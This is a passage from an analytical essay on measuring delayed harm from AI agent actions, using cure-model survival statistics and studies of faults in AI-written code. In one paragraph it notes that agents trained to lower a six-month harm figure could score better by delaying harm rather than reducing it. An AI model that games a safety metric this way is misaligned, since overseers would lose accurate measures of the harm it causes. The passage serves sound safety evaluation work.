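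Broadwater and Broadwater also tested whether they could predict the hidden failures. They trained a model on the results of the five-sample run, using the wording and meaning of each prompt, and ranked the prompts that had not failed in that run by predicted risk. In the riskiest tenth of the Qwen prompts, 40.8% failed in the longer run, compared with 16.0% of all the ranked Qwen prompts. For Gemma, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%. Ranking the Qwen prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well.

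Cases with identical clean records can therefore differ in risk, and their features predict some of the difference. The same may be true of agent actions that have caused no harm so far. But about three quarters of the hidden Qwen failures lay outside the top tenth of the ranking, so a low ranking doesn't mean a prompt is safe.

### Samples are not months

To convert a number of samples into a length of time, we need to know how often the prompt is used. A prompt that fails once in a million samples and is used once a day has an even chance of going about 1,900 years without a failure. A similar conversion is possible for some code changes. If a fault appears only for rare inputs, each run of the function counts as a sample, and the delay in months is the number of runs before the fault appears divided by the number of runs per month.

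The conversion also assumes that conditions stay the same. Broadwater and Broadwater held the model and its settings fixed and treated a prompt's chance of failure as constant in their calculations. Over two years, other programmers edit the code around an agent's change and customers start using it in new ways, so a fault that no input could reach at first may become easy to reach.

A more basic difference is what the two kinds of study observe. A classifier or another model judges each response as soon as it appears, so the studies measure how often a model produces something unsafe. They don't follow a response to see whether or when it harms anyone, so if each response is an action, they can't measure the delay between the action and the harm.

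A company also can't get another year of follow-up as quickly as researchers can generate another thousand responses. It could still borrow random selection from Davidov and colleagues. If checking old actions is expensive, the company could pick a tenth of them at random, investigate those thoroughly for two years, and count each one ten times. That would estimate harm within two years at about a tenth of the cost, though with more chance error.

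### What a dated figure leaves out

The main objection to the third view is that a six-month figure leaves out any harm that happens later, even in month seven. In the earlier example, two groups eventually cause equal harm, but with mean delays of 6 and 24 months. A company that relied on the six-month figures would prefer the slower group. Training agents to lower their six-month figure could make matters worse, because an agent would score better by delaying harm as well as by reducing it.

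A later date reduces this problem but requires a longer wait, because reporting harm within five years without extrapolation takes five years of records. Developers who have to decide sooner still need assumptions about the delays, although a one-year forecast depends less on those assumptions than π does.

Sometimes, too, "never" is true for a known reason. Sy and Taylor studied patients with tonsil cancer, whom radiation cures if it kills every cancer cell. Nearly all recurrences come within a certain period, so doctors have a biological reason, as well as a flat survival curve, to think that patients who survive beyond it are cured. Among agent actions, edits in a destroyed sandbox are an obvious example, and Karakatsoulis's model accounts for such cases. If a report of harm by a date lists those edits only as harmless so far, it leaves out that they can never cause harm.

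Sceptics can accept such cases without estimating π. In the version of the running example with destroyed sandboxes, the company could report after six months that 190 of the 1,000 actions have caused harm, 350 can no longer cause any, and 460 might still do so. The two sides would then disagree only about the 460. Supporters of the mixture model would estimate how many of them will never cause harm, while sceptics would estimate only how many are likely to cause harm by a given date.

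## What short follow-up does to the estimates

With long enough follow-up, all three views give much the same answer. When follow-up is short, the plateau and a fitted curve both give a wrong value for the never-harmful share π. The plateau overestimates π by an amount that depends only on how much harm is still to come. A fitted curve may come closer to the truth, but it can be too high or too low, and it is often impossible to tell which from the record. The evidence on the size of these errors comes from cancer trials and simulations. No published study appears to have cut a log of AI actions short and compared the early estimates with what happened later.

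### The plateau makes actions look safer

As noted earlier, a plateau read at the end of follow-up overstates π by

S(τ) − π = (1 − π)S_u(τ).

The right-hand side is the share of all actions that will cause harm but have not done so yet. In the running example, these are the 110 silent harmful actions at six months. This share cannot be negative, so the plateau never falls below π except through chance error.

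For a careful agent, the absolute error is smaller, but short follow-up misses the same fraction of the harmful actions. Taking S(τ) as the plateau implies an ever-harmful probability of 1 − S(τ), which equals (1 − π)(1 − S_u(τ)). This is too low by a fraction S_u(τ), whatever π is. If only 1% of actions are ever harmful, with the same delays as before, the plateau at six months is 0.994 and the true share of never-harmful actions is 0.990. The difference is only 0.004, but the company has missed 37% of the harmful actions.

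Ibi and Omori (2026), in *Cure rate estimation with insufficient follow-up*, simulated trials with 3,000 days of follow-up and exponential survival times for the uncured. Their results closely match the formula. When 22% of the uncured outlasted the follow-up, the average plateau was 0.379 for a true cured share of 0.20, and 0.611 for a true share of 0.50. When only about 2% outlasted it, a true share of 0.20 gave a plateau of 0.215. In the 22% case, the heavy-tailed correction described earlier lowered the estimate only from 0.379 to 0.342, still well above the true share of 0.20.

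How fast the error shrinks depends on the tail of the delays. The next table compares the running example with lognormal delays, which Boag used for cancer. The lognormal delays have a median of 6 months, and their logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of the harms come between 25 days and 3.7 years after the action. The true π is 0.70 in both cases.

| Follow-up | Plateau, exponential delays | Plateau, lognormal delays | Lognormal harms still to come, per 1,000 actions |
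|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.81 | 0.85 | 150 |
| 12 months | 0.74 | 0.81 | 109 |
| 24 months | 0.705 | 0.77 | 73 |
| 5 years | 0.70 | 0.74 | 37 |
| 10 years | 0.70 | 0.72 | 20 |

After two years, the exponential record is good enough for almost any purpose, but the lognormal record is still missing a quarter of the harm. With 1,000 actions, the usual 95% interval around the lognormal plateau would run from about 0.75 to 0.80 and exclude the true value.

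The lognormal curve could also easily be mistaken for a plateau before it levels off. Between the fifth and tenth years, only 17 of the 1,000 actions cause harm, or one every three and a half months, but more than 17 others cause harm later. The curve would take almost 20 years to come within one percentage point of π.

### Slow harm can reverse a ranking

A company may care more about which actions are riskier than about the exact value of π. Suppose 30% of actions of each of two kinds eventually cause harm, after an average of one month for the first kind and 24 months for the second. After six months, the plateaus are 0.70 and 0.93, so the first kind appears to be harmful 30% of the time and the second only 7%. With 1,000 actions of each kind, the company would log about 299 harms from the first and 66 from the second. That difference would be statistically significant, and logging more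 actions over the same six months would make the company more confident in the false conclusion that the first kind is more likely to cause harm.

The slow kind could look better even if it were far worse. The last column below shows its plateau if all its actions eventually caused harm.

| Follow-up | Fast kind, 30% harmful | Slow kind, 30% harmful | Slow kind, 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
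| 12 months | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 24 months | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 5 years | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

For more than eight months, a kind of action that always ends in harm would rank as safer than one that is harmless 70% of the time.

The ranking is sound if both kinds have the same delays and the same follow-up, because the plateau then misses the same fraction of harm in each. The company described earlier has three years of records on its old model and four months on its new one. If both models behave exactly as in the running example, the old model's plateau is 0.70 and the new one's is 0.85, so the new model seems to have halved the harm. Comparing both models at four months after each action corrects this error, because the old model's curve was also at 0.85 at four months. This comparison does not help if the new model's mistakes take longer to surface.

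### Why fitted curves miss in both directions

A fitted curve estimates the harm still to come from how fast the harms are slowing down. After one month of the running example, the slowdown is only from 24 harms in the first half to 22 in the second. The correction for light tails turns those counts into 24² / (24 − 22) = 288 harmful actions out of 1,000, which gives a π of 0.71. But chance easily moves a few harms from one half to the other:

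| Harms in first half | Harms in second half | Estimated π |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 20 | 0.89 |
| 25 | 21 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 22 | 0.71 |
| 23 | 23 | 0 |

If one harm had occurred slightly later, in the second half of the follow-up period instead of the first, the estimated share of actions that will never cause harm would drop from 0.71 to zero. Each half would then contain 23 harms, so there would be no sign of harms slowing down, and under the best-fitting model every action would eventually cause harm.

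Exact dates hardly improve the estimates. In roughly four out of ten such logs, the most likely value of π would be exactly zero, and in about two out of ten it would be above 0.90. Only about one log in ten would give an estimate within 0.10 of the true value. The likelihood is so flat that small chance differences in timing push the estimate to one end of its range or the other. The upper end is the height of the plateau, which is close to 1 in a log with short follow-up.

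By month six the estimate is much steadier, provided that delays really are exponential. But if they follow the lognormal distribution above, an exponential curve matched to the harms in the first and second years levels off at 0.76, barely below the plateau of 0.77, although the true share is 0.70. The harms drop so steeply after the first year that the exponential curve predicts almost none after the second. Fitting a long-tailed curve to short-tailed delays tends to cause the opposite error. The curve predicts that some of the silent actions will cause late harms that never come, so the estimate of π is too low.

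The fit is less stable when a high share of actions will never cause harm, because there are fewer harms from which to estimate the delay curve. In simulations by Silva-Resende and colleagues, the estimated waiting times from short records of 100 subjects had a standard deviation of 36 when three quarters of subjects were cured, but only 2.0 when a quarter were. For an agent that rarely does harm, the size of the log is therefore a poor guide to how precisely the delay curve can be estimated, since a log of 10,000 actions with 40 harms contains only 40 delays.

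### Cancer trials analysed twice

One way to measure these errors in real data is to fit a model early and fit it again after more follow-up. Othus, Bansal and colleagues did this in *Bias in Mean Survival From Fitting Cure Models With Limited Follow-Up* (2020), using six leukaemia trials run by SWOG, an American network for cancer research. For each trial they analysed the data available when the researchers first saw the results, then data with further follow-up. They compared estimates of mean survival, which depend heavily on the cured share because cured patients can live for decades.

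In four of the six trials the early estimate was higher than the later one, in one it was lower, and in another it hardly changed. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues conclude that nobody could have predicted the direction. One would expect higher early estimates if early fits count slow relapses as cures, but five trials with a clear difference are too few to establish a tendency. If both directions were equally likely, the early estimate would be higher in at least four of the five about one time in five.

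With short follow-up, a single dataset can produce estimates of the cured share that are too low for one outcome and too high for another. *The Extrapolation Performance of Survival Models for Data With a Cure Fraction* (Kearns, Stevenson and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier case study built on a simulated trial. For death, the true cured share was 40%, and most of the uncured had died by 150 months. Weibull cure models fitted to the first 40 months matched the observed deaths well but underestimated the cured share. For time to disease progression or death, the true cured share was 15%. The standard mixture cure model estimated it at 43% with 40 months of follow-up (95% interval 30% to 57%) and at 15% with 153 months.

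The early interval excluded the true value by a wide margin because, like the narrow intervals discussed earlier, it did not account for uncertainty about the curve's shape.

### A simulation with a known answer

The true cured share is rarely known in real trials, so Kearns and colleagues simulated trials and set it at 25%. Uncured patients' survival times followed a Weibull distribution with a mean of 2.33 years, and cured patients died at the ordinary rates for the English population. The simulated trials had 100, 300 or 600 patients and lasted two, four or eight years, with 200 datasets for each combination and 1,800 in all.

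| Follow-up | All patients still alive | Uncured patients still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 63.9% | 52.6% |
| 4 years | 34.8% | 14.5% |
| 8 years | 22.7% | 0.3% |

They fitted five cure models to each dataset. The Weibull model had the correct form, and the lognormal model did not. A third model used splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces that can take many shapes. The last two were "dynamic" models, whose parameters may drift over time. In the "damped" version, the drift fades beyond the end of the data.

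With two years of follow-up, no model estimated the cured share well. The Weibull and spline models' estimates averaged between 30% and 35%, depending on the number of patients, and the dynamic models' averaged about 45%. The lognormal model's average estimate was too low, even after eight years, when nearly all the uncured patients had died. Longer follow-up improved the results much more than adding patients did. With two years of data, increasing the number of patients from 100 to 600 made almost no difference to the predictions of four of the five models. It made the lognormal model's predictions more consistent but no more accurate.

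These results count against relying on an early fit to estimate π, but treating all survivors as cured is less accurate still. At two years, 64% of patients were alive, 39 percentage points above the true cured share. Every model that overestimated the share did so by less than that on average. This supports the second view's claim that even an uncertain correction can bring an estimate closer to the truth, although 64% was still a correct upper limit.

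The simulations also seem to support the third view. After two years, the dynamic models overestimated the cured share the most, yet they predicted future death rates better than the Weibull model. As in the earlier prompt example, a forecast can be good even when the split between "cured" and "not yet" is wrong.

But the researchers' measure of accuracy made it easier for models with the wrong cured share to score well. It averaged the error in the logarithm of the death rate over 40 years. After the first eight years, nearly everyone still alive was cured and died at population rates, which the researchers had supplied to all five models. The split between cured and uncured matters more in the earlier period, which is the relevant one for forecasting harm within two or three years of an agent's action. The results show that a model can get π wrong and still forecast death rates well on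 average over 40 years, but they don't show that its short-term forecasts are reliable.

Kearns and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how well such models would do in practice, because real analysts don't know exactly how long cured patients will live. This caveat matters less for agents, because never-harmful actions cause no harm by definition, so analysts don't have to guess a background rate for them. The simulations also used one simple delay curve for the uncured. Real delays may be more irregular, and this caveat applies fully to agents.

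### When a year of data was enough

Whether follow-up counts as short depends on how long the delays are. In CAR-T therapy, doctors take a cancer patient's immune cells, modify their genes so that the cells attack the cancer, and return them to the patient. In the ZUMA-1 trial, doctors gave it to 101 people with aggressive lymphomas that had resisted other treatment or come back. The investigators published results four times, when every patient had been followed for at least 12, 24, 36 and 48 months.

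*Predicting Survival for Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-Cell Therapy* (Vadgama, Mann and colleagues, 2022) fitted a range of models to each data release and compared their predictions with survival at 48 months, when 44 of the 101 patients were alive. Among models fitted to the 12-month data, those with a cured group did best. The largest overestimate from any model was 8.3%, from a cure model, and the largest underestimate was 33.5%, from an ordinary Weibull model with no cured group.

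Some cure models still failed on the 12-month data. Those with exponential, lognormal or log-logistic delays showed no clear plateau, and the models with the lowest cured shares gave the worst predictions. From the 24-month release onwards, all the mixture cure models gave similar projections and stable estimates of the cured share. They probably succeeded this early because the disease moves fast. Patients who don't respond relapse quickly, and doctors already believed that patients who survive the first year have much better prospects.

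Harper, Hansell and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Mixture Cure Models*, tested how early follow-up could have stopped. They reconstructed patient records from the published ZUMA-1 survival curves and cut them at three earlier points. The cure models closely matched the long-term survival in the full data when less than 60% of patients were still censored, but did not reproduce it when 60% or 70% were.

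The fraction of eventual events that have already happened is a better guide to whether a record is ready than a 60% censoring threshold. In the running example, 70% of actions are never harmful, so censoring can never fall below 70%. About 56% of the ZUMA-1 patients had died by four years, so roughly 70% of those deaths had occurred at 60% censoring, and a little over half at 70% censoring. In the running example, 70% of the harm has occurred after about seven months, or about 17 months with the lognormal delays. A company can't calculate this fraction directly, because it would need to know π first.

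Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also found, in several groups of bone marrow transplant patients, that the follow-up needed depends on how quickly events occur. Some high-risk groups had enough follow-up for a cure model, while some lower-risk groups did not, despite being watched for longer. By analogy, a log of reckless actions that fail within days may have enough follow-up before a much longer log of careful actions does.

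### What the better fits had in common

The fits that did well mostly came from records in which events had already slowed markedly, and they tended to make weak assumptions about the shape of the delays. In the simulations by Kearns and colleagues, the spline and dynamic models performed about as well as the correct Weibull model, and with longer follow-up they avoided the lognormal model's persistent error. The damped model did well even though its form was wrong, which suggests that it helps to let a trend fade instead of extending it indefinitely.

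The spline model did well partly because of its flexibility, but also because it usually reduced to the Weibull model, which was the correct one. The researchers chose the number of pieces in each spline using a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalises complexity. With two years of data on 300 patients, they ended up with the simplest version in 78% of cases, and that version is the Weibull model itself. If no simple spline had resembled the true curve, a short record might not have contained enough events to reveal the curve's shape.

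How closely the models fitted the existing data did not show which were better. In the simulations, the lognormal cure model fitted the observed period about as well as the others but gave biased predictions. Kearns and colleagues also cite an analysis of ovarian cancer records in which a Weibull cure model gave the more plausible cured share despite fitting worse. In the ZUMA-1 data, Harper and colleagues found the fit statistics inconsistent at every cut.

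Ordinary cross-validation, which means training a model on part of the data and scoring it on the rest, is a limited way to choose between these models. The cases held back for scoring have been followed for no longer than the others, so they can't show what happens after follow-up ends. Checking each model's predictions against later harms, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem. Esibe (2025), in *Advanced Survival Model Selection Techniques for Health Economic Evaluations*, tried cross-validation on eight cancer datasets chosen partly because their curves level off. It improved the predictions modestly in about half of them. In all eight, it favoured flexible spline models over mixture cure models, despite the plateaus.

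Agreement between different curves is more informative than the fit of any one of them. In ZUMA-1, the estimated cured share stopped depending on the choice of curve as the data matured. In the simulations, the five models' average estimates after only two years ranged from below 25% to about 45%, so an analyst who had fitted all five would have had good reason to distrust each one. Agreement is informative only if the curves have different tails, since the Weibull and spline models usually agreed only because they were the same model.

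## How long faults in AI-written code take to appear

For most kinds of AI action, nobody has measured how long harm takes to appear. Code is a partial exception because a project's version history contains the date and author of every edit, usually with a note on its purpose. Researchers can therefore follow an agent's work for months after a project accepts it. So far they have about a year of data on code by AI agents. The evidence on faults that remain in code for longer comes mostly from code that people wrote.

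### How soon someone changes an agent's lines

Rahman and colleagues followed each of 648,959 lines of code, from 2,794 merged changes, for at least five months. They separated Devin, which its maker offers as an autonomous engineer, from four "supervised assistants" (GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code), whose work a developer normally starts and reviews.

| Who wrote the lines | Changed within 14 days | Changed by the end of 2025 |
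|---|---|---|
| Supervised assistants | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| Devin | 12.0% | 38.0% |
| People | 9.6% | 34.5% |

These percentages weight every merged change equally, however many lines it added. If every line counts equally instead, Devin's percentage drops from 38.0% to 23.6%, largely because one merged change contains 41.6% of Devin's lines.

Among the lines that someone changed, the median time to change was 40 days. That median covers only changes made before observation stopped, so it will rise as slower changes are recorded. Most lines had not changed at all, and the researchers had watched those for a median of 218 days.

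Programmers may change a line that has no fault or leave a faulty one alone. They were also slower to change lines in test files, whether an assistant or a human had written them. About 36% of the assistants' lines were in test files, compared with 24% of the human lines.

Within the same projects, agents' lines changed at about the same rate as human lines in the first two weeks, but at a 35% lower rate after 90 days. The agents' code may have needed less repair, or its faults may have taken longer to appear. Rahman and colleagues reasoned that if the faults took longer to appear, bug fixes should make up a larger share of later edits to agents' code than to human code. The shares were close, at 35.6% for agents' code and 32.5% for human code. But this check can only detect faults that somebody had fixed by the end of 2025.

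They also tried to predict which of the files that agents had worked on would change, and when. A simple model using a file's size and recent edits predicted fairly well whether a file would change, scoring 0.78 where guessing scores 0.5. To predict when, they sorted the changes into four periods, from within a day to more than a month. The best models scored 0.31, against 0.25 for guessing. If the timing of harm is as hard to predict, the delay part of a cure model could do little more than give every action the same average curve.

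### The same lines analysed 88 ways

Other researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about whether agents' code lasts. In November, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reanalysed the same merged changes in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* to find out how much of the conflict was due to differences in method. They ran 88 analyses, varying choices such as how to track a line through renamed files and what counts as a change. The analyses form four sets of 22 because the team compared each of two groups of agents with people, both within the same projects and across all projects.

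For the supervised assistants, the direction of the result hardly depended on the method. Within the same projects, 11 of the 22 analyses found that their code lasted longer than human code, 10 found no significant difference and one found that it changed sooner. Across projects, 15 of the 22 analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code when every line counted as independent evidence, but only three did after accounting for the fact that one edit often changes many lines in the same project. Within projects, none found a difference for Devin, but only 31 projects had both kinds of code, so the comparison could have missed any difference smaller than threefold.

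A log of harms would have the same problem, because several actions in one codebase can fail from a shared cause. Suppose the 1,000 actions in the running example come from 50 codebases with 20 actions each, and outcomes within a codebase have a correlation of 0.1. The 95% interval for harm within six months then widens from about 17–21% to 15–23%.

The re-analysis also tested how reliably software detects changes to a line of code. One of the researchers traced 299 lines by hand and compared the results with those of three automatic trackers. When the best tracker reported a change, it was right 98.7% of the time. A tracker that looks only at line numbers was right 36% of the time, and it overstated how often lines change by a factor of about 2.4.

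The team used keyword rules and three language models to classify 5,303 edits by why programmers had made them, then checked both methods against 618 edits the team had labelled by hand. The keyword rules agreed poorly with the hand labels, but the models agreed with them about as well as two people agreed with each other. After correcting for the models' errors, the team estimated that about one edit in four fixed a defect, with nearly the same share for the assistants (24.0%), Devin (24.4%) and people (23.6%).

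### Bug fixes in the first year

Bug fixes are a better sign of harm than edits in general, though a programmer may fix a fault before it hurts anyone. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agents' lines and human lines changed at similar overall rates, but by 180 days bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones. The rate of all corrective changes, which also include security fixes and reversals, was 49% higher for agents, with a wide 95% interval of 5% to 112%.

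The timing of fixes helps show whether agents' code has more faults or only faults that surface sooner. Fixes came fastest in the first few weeks for both agents' and humans' code. The agents' curve rose above the human curve early, and the two then stayed roughly parallel. If agents' faults only surfaced sooner, the human curve should eventually reach the agents' curve. It had not done so by the end of the study, which suggests a higher ever-harmful probability for agents' code, but a year is too short to rule out the curves meeting later.

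The result may also depend on how the researchers identified bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data and also found no overall difference between agents and people. However, whether agents' code needed more correction depended on how they classified the edits.

Other comparisons are just as mixed. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged changes by agents with 2,275 by people in Python projects. The agents were no more likely to introduce bugs, and most of the differences were not significant. But many of the faults would have had at most six months to appear, because the data end on 20 November 2025 and Codex, which produced most of the agents' changes in the wider dataset, was released only that May.

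Kraishan (2026) found in *Not All Agents Are Equal* that, within 90 days of merging, projects reversed 6.1% of changes by Codex, 14.5% by Devin and 11.5% by people. These gaps may partly reflect differences in the tasks, since developers choose which agent gets which job. Takerngsaksiri and others, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that 3.68% of agents' changes needed a verified fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of human changes.

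### Issues that stay in AI-written code

A fault can also remain in the code unfixed. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic code checkers on 302,579 commits (saved sets of edits) by AI tools in 6,299 projects. The checkers flagged 484,366 issues that the AI tools had introduced. Of the 464,900 issues the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code.

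| Time since the AI tool introduced the issue | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of issues that remain barely depends on their age, whereas a steady rate of removal would leave far fewer of the oldest ones. This plateau would make sense if projects remove most issues within weeks and leave the rest indefinitely. But the four rows describe different groups of issues, with each issue checked only once, and the rise from 21.3% to 28.2% shows that the groups aren't alike.

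Labelling errors could also account for part of the flat level. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, and their accuracy figures imply that the software had wrongly marked about 6 of 51 removed issues as still present. At that rate, the software would mark about 12% of issues as still present even if projects had removed them all.

Most of these issues (89.3%) are "code smells", such as unused variables, which make a program harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. Correctness problems, which make up 6.0%, are more relevant to harm. In one case, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. This caused a runtime error, which a maintainer fixed three weeks later. In another, Devin passed on a variable that did not exist, and the fix took 42 days. In December 2024, Devin also added a web request with no time limit, which can hang indefinitely if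 the remote service does not respond. The request was still there when the researchers last checked. Any harm depends on an outage at the remote service, so the lack of harm so far is weak evidence that the request is safe.

### Older faults in code that people wrote

Two benchmarks for coding agents contain data on longer delays. Both use faults from the history of open-source projects. People presumably wrote most of the code, but neither benchmark labels it by author.

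*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collects 4,068 bugs that were present in one past version of each of 100 projects. In that version, the lines that programmers later repaired had gone unchanged for a median of 481 days, and the repair came a median of 293 days later. Together, these figures suggest that a typical fault in this collection lasted around two years, although medians don't strictly add up.

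The faults that Lieret and colleagues counted probably lasted longer than the typical fault. A snapshot of a project contains a disproportionate number of long-lasting faults, because short-lived ones are less likely to be present when it is taken. If faults lasted six months on average, with exponential durations, those present on any given day would last a year on average. Lieret and colleagues also chose the version of each project with the most bugs present at once, which may have strengthened the effect. However, they counted only bugs that somebody eventually fixed, which leaves out the longest-lasting ones.

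Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, measured the delay from when the fault was introduced. Their benchmark, Foresight-SWE, has 212 pairs of changes, where the first change introduced a fault and the second repaired it. In one pair, a contributor to the Python testing tool Pytest changed how it recognises isolated Python installations. The change passed review, but 23 days later it was causing problems for users of a popular package manager, and a repair followed on day 25.

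The median time between the two changes was 88 days, the mean was 158 and the longest was 1,215. The mean is 1.8 times the median, compared with 1.44 times for exponential delays, so the tail is somewhat longer than exponential. A Weibull curve with the same mean and median has a shape of about 0.8. On that curve, about a third of the repairs come after five months, a tenth after a year and 1% after about 2.6 years. On a lognormal curve matched in the same way, the last 1% come after 3 years.

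These waits overstate how long faults take to appear because they include the time from the first complaint to the repair, but that time is usually short. Patel and colleagues found a median of 5.3 days from report to fix in the bug tracker of Django, a web framework. A larger bias makes the waits too short, because both changes in a pair had to fall between 2021 and 2026, so a fault from 2024 that surfaces in 2030 could not be included.

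Patel and colleagues provide some evidence that delays in human code can serve as a guide to AI-written code. They gave eleven models the tasks from the first change in each pair. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they completed the task and also avoided the later fault in only 14.8% of cases. So about three quarters of the solutions that passed the original tests had all or part of the weakness in the human version. If agents make the same mistakes as people in the same places, those mistakes should take about as long to appear. Agents may also make mistakes that people don't, which this benchmark can't detect.

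### Estimating how many bugs are left

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) estimates faults that are slow to appear, using 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. It collects 2,457 bugs that were already present on that date and that maintainers fixed in the next 18 months. People probably wrote most of this code, since Xia and Miller saw no meaningful rise in agents' contributions until May 2025. One of the PROBE researchers checked 100 of the bugs by hand and found that 12 did not belong in the collection.

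The team wanted to know how many more of the old bugs maintainers would fix in later years. They measured time in bug-fixing commits instead of days, because otherwise a quiet month for the maintainers would look like a shortage of bugs. If a project made N such commits during the 18 months, a bug fixed at the x-th contributes

f(x) / F(N)

to the likelihood, where f is the density of the waiting time and F(N) is the fraction of all eventual fixes that come by the N-th commit. Unlike the likelihood for a log of actions, this one has no factor for silent cases, because nobody knows how many unfixed bugs there are. It is as if the company in the running example had the dates of the 190 harms and no list of the other 810 actions. The estimate therefore depends only on how quickly the fixes were slowing down.

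The appendix gives results for three curves, fitted to the 17 projects with at least 25 bugs each. Those projects account for 2,445 of the bugs.

| Fitted curve | Fixed within 5 years | Fixed within 10 years | Ever fixed | Share of all fixes made within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5,195 | 7,197 | 13,030 | 55% |
| Weibull | 5,326 | 7,471 | 15,089 | 50% |
| Lognormal | 5,884 | 9,389 | 747,859 | 1.3% |

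The three curves agree fairly closely for five years and tolerably well for ten, but their totals for bugs ever fixed differ by a factor of 57. Paina and colleagues state that the data put no finite upper limit on the number of bugs. They add that a curve with no fixes after the last day of the study would fit equally well.

The lognormal curve fitted best. As a check, the team refitted all three curves to the first half of each project's bug-fixing commits and predicted how many of the bugs would be fixed in the second half. The actual number was 1,049. The exponential curve predicted 928, the Weibull 957 and the lognormal 1,008, so the fixes were declining more slowly than any of the curves predicted.

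The best-fitting curve, a lognormal, has a median wait of about 6 million bug-fixing commits. The busiest project made 979 in 18 months, and at that pace half of its bugs would still be unfixed after some 9,000 years. So although the lognormal model has no never-fixed group, it implies that a large share of bugs will effectively never be fixed.

There is independent evidence of such a reservoir of unfixed bugs. Paina and colleagues also had coding agents search the 2025 code for bugs. Of the findings that did not match a known fix, a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% as real bugs, and a human grader mostly agreed with the panel. The researchers estimate that, at the current pace, more than two thirds of the agents' valid findings would stay unfixed for at least a decade. Many of these bugs may be harmless, and others may do harm that nobody reports. If projects start using agents to clear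 them, the bugs will be fixed much sooner than any curve fitted to the old pace would predict.

Like SWE-sweep, PROBE starts from a snapshot, so the faults that appear fastest were already gone when counting began. Its curves describe how long old bugs last from a given date. Delays after a new change by an agent should be shorter on average.

### How long a record each view would need

On the first view, analysts have to wait until almost all the harm has appeared. For the repairs in Foresight-SWE, that would take about two and a half to three years, and that sample leaves out the slowest faults. On PROBE's exponential curve, which has the shortest tail of the three, 45% of the fixes come after ten years. Widespread use of coding agents began around May 2025, so in December 2026 most of their code is less than 20 months old. No record of that code can yet support a plateau estimate. For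 now, analysts who take the first view can set only an upper limit on the cured fraction. Xia and Miller's 180-day figure, for example, implies that at most 96% of agents' lines will never need a bug fix.

The second view would take the missing delays from other sources, and the answer depends heavily on the source. Two estimates can be made from the same figure, 4.0% of agents' lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days, ignoring lines that someone deletes first. On the Weibull curve matched to Foresight-SWE, 71% of fixes arrive within 180 days, so about 5.6% of lines would ever need one. If the median delay is two years, as SWE-sweep might suggest, and delays are exponential, only 16% of fixes arrive within 180 days and the share is about 25%. A company would need to know which delay pattern its own faults resemble, and PROBE shows that even 18 months of fixes from 17 projects could not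 determine the shape of the tail.

The third view is the only one that existing records of AI-written code can satisfy. Figures for 90 and 180 days are already available, and a one-year figure is possible for anything merged before December 2025. Forecasts a few years ahead are reasonable, since PROBE's three curves differ by only 13% at five years. But half of the repairs in Foresight-SWE took longer than 88 days, so a 90-day count like Kraishan's would miss about half of the faults in that sample. A one-year count would catch about nine in ten of them, but it would catch a far smaller share of faults in general if SWE-sweep's longer delays are closer to the truth.

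## Harm that goes unnoticed and records that end for a reason

All the estimates so far depend on somebody noticing and logging any harm an action causes. But a customer may pay a wrong invoice from an agent without complaining, and engineers may repair an outage without tracing it to the agent's change. Longer follow-up doesn't add these harms to the log. The way observation ends can also distort the log, for instance if a company loses track of the changes that were most likely to fail.

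### When only some harms are noticed

Write d for the fraction of harms that anyone ever notices and links to the action. If the chance of noticing a harm doesn't depend on how long the harm took to appear, the recorded fraction of actions without harm at time t is

1 − d(1 − π)(1 − S_u(t)).

As t grows, S_u(t) falls to zero and the curve levels off at 1 − d(1 − π). If the never-harmful share π is 0.70 and d is 0.5, the curve levels off at 0.85, however long the company waits. In the running example, 150 of the 300 harmful actions stay in the log as harmless.

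No test of follow-up can detect this, because the recorded curve has exactly the form of a mixture cure model with a cured share of 0.85 and the same delays as before. A log in which 30% of actions are harmful and people notice half of the harms therefore looks the same as one in which 15% are harmful and people notice them all. The tests check whether recorded harms have stopped, and in both logs they have. The RECeUS check would pass the incomplete log at 19 months, instead of the 20 it would take if people noticed every harm, because the missing harms make the cured group look larger.

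A plateau of 0.85 fits any π from 0 to 0.85, depending on d. When a range like this comes from a short record, waiting lowers its upper end, but here waiting has no effect once the curve is flat. The plateau is still a valid upper limit on π if the log contains no false reports of harm. Reporting the share of actions that cause harm by a given date doesn't solve the problem either, since the six-month figure would be 9.5% instead of 19%.

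Comparisons between agents can also mislead if one agent's mistakes are harder to notice. Suppose 30% of one agent's actions are harmful and people notice 80% of those harms, while 40% of another agent's actions are harmful and people notice 40% of those harms. The plateaus are 0.76 and 0.84, so the agent that causes harm more often looks safer.

### Incidents found months later

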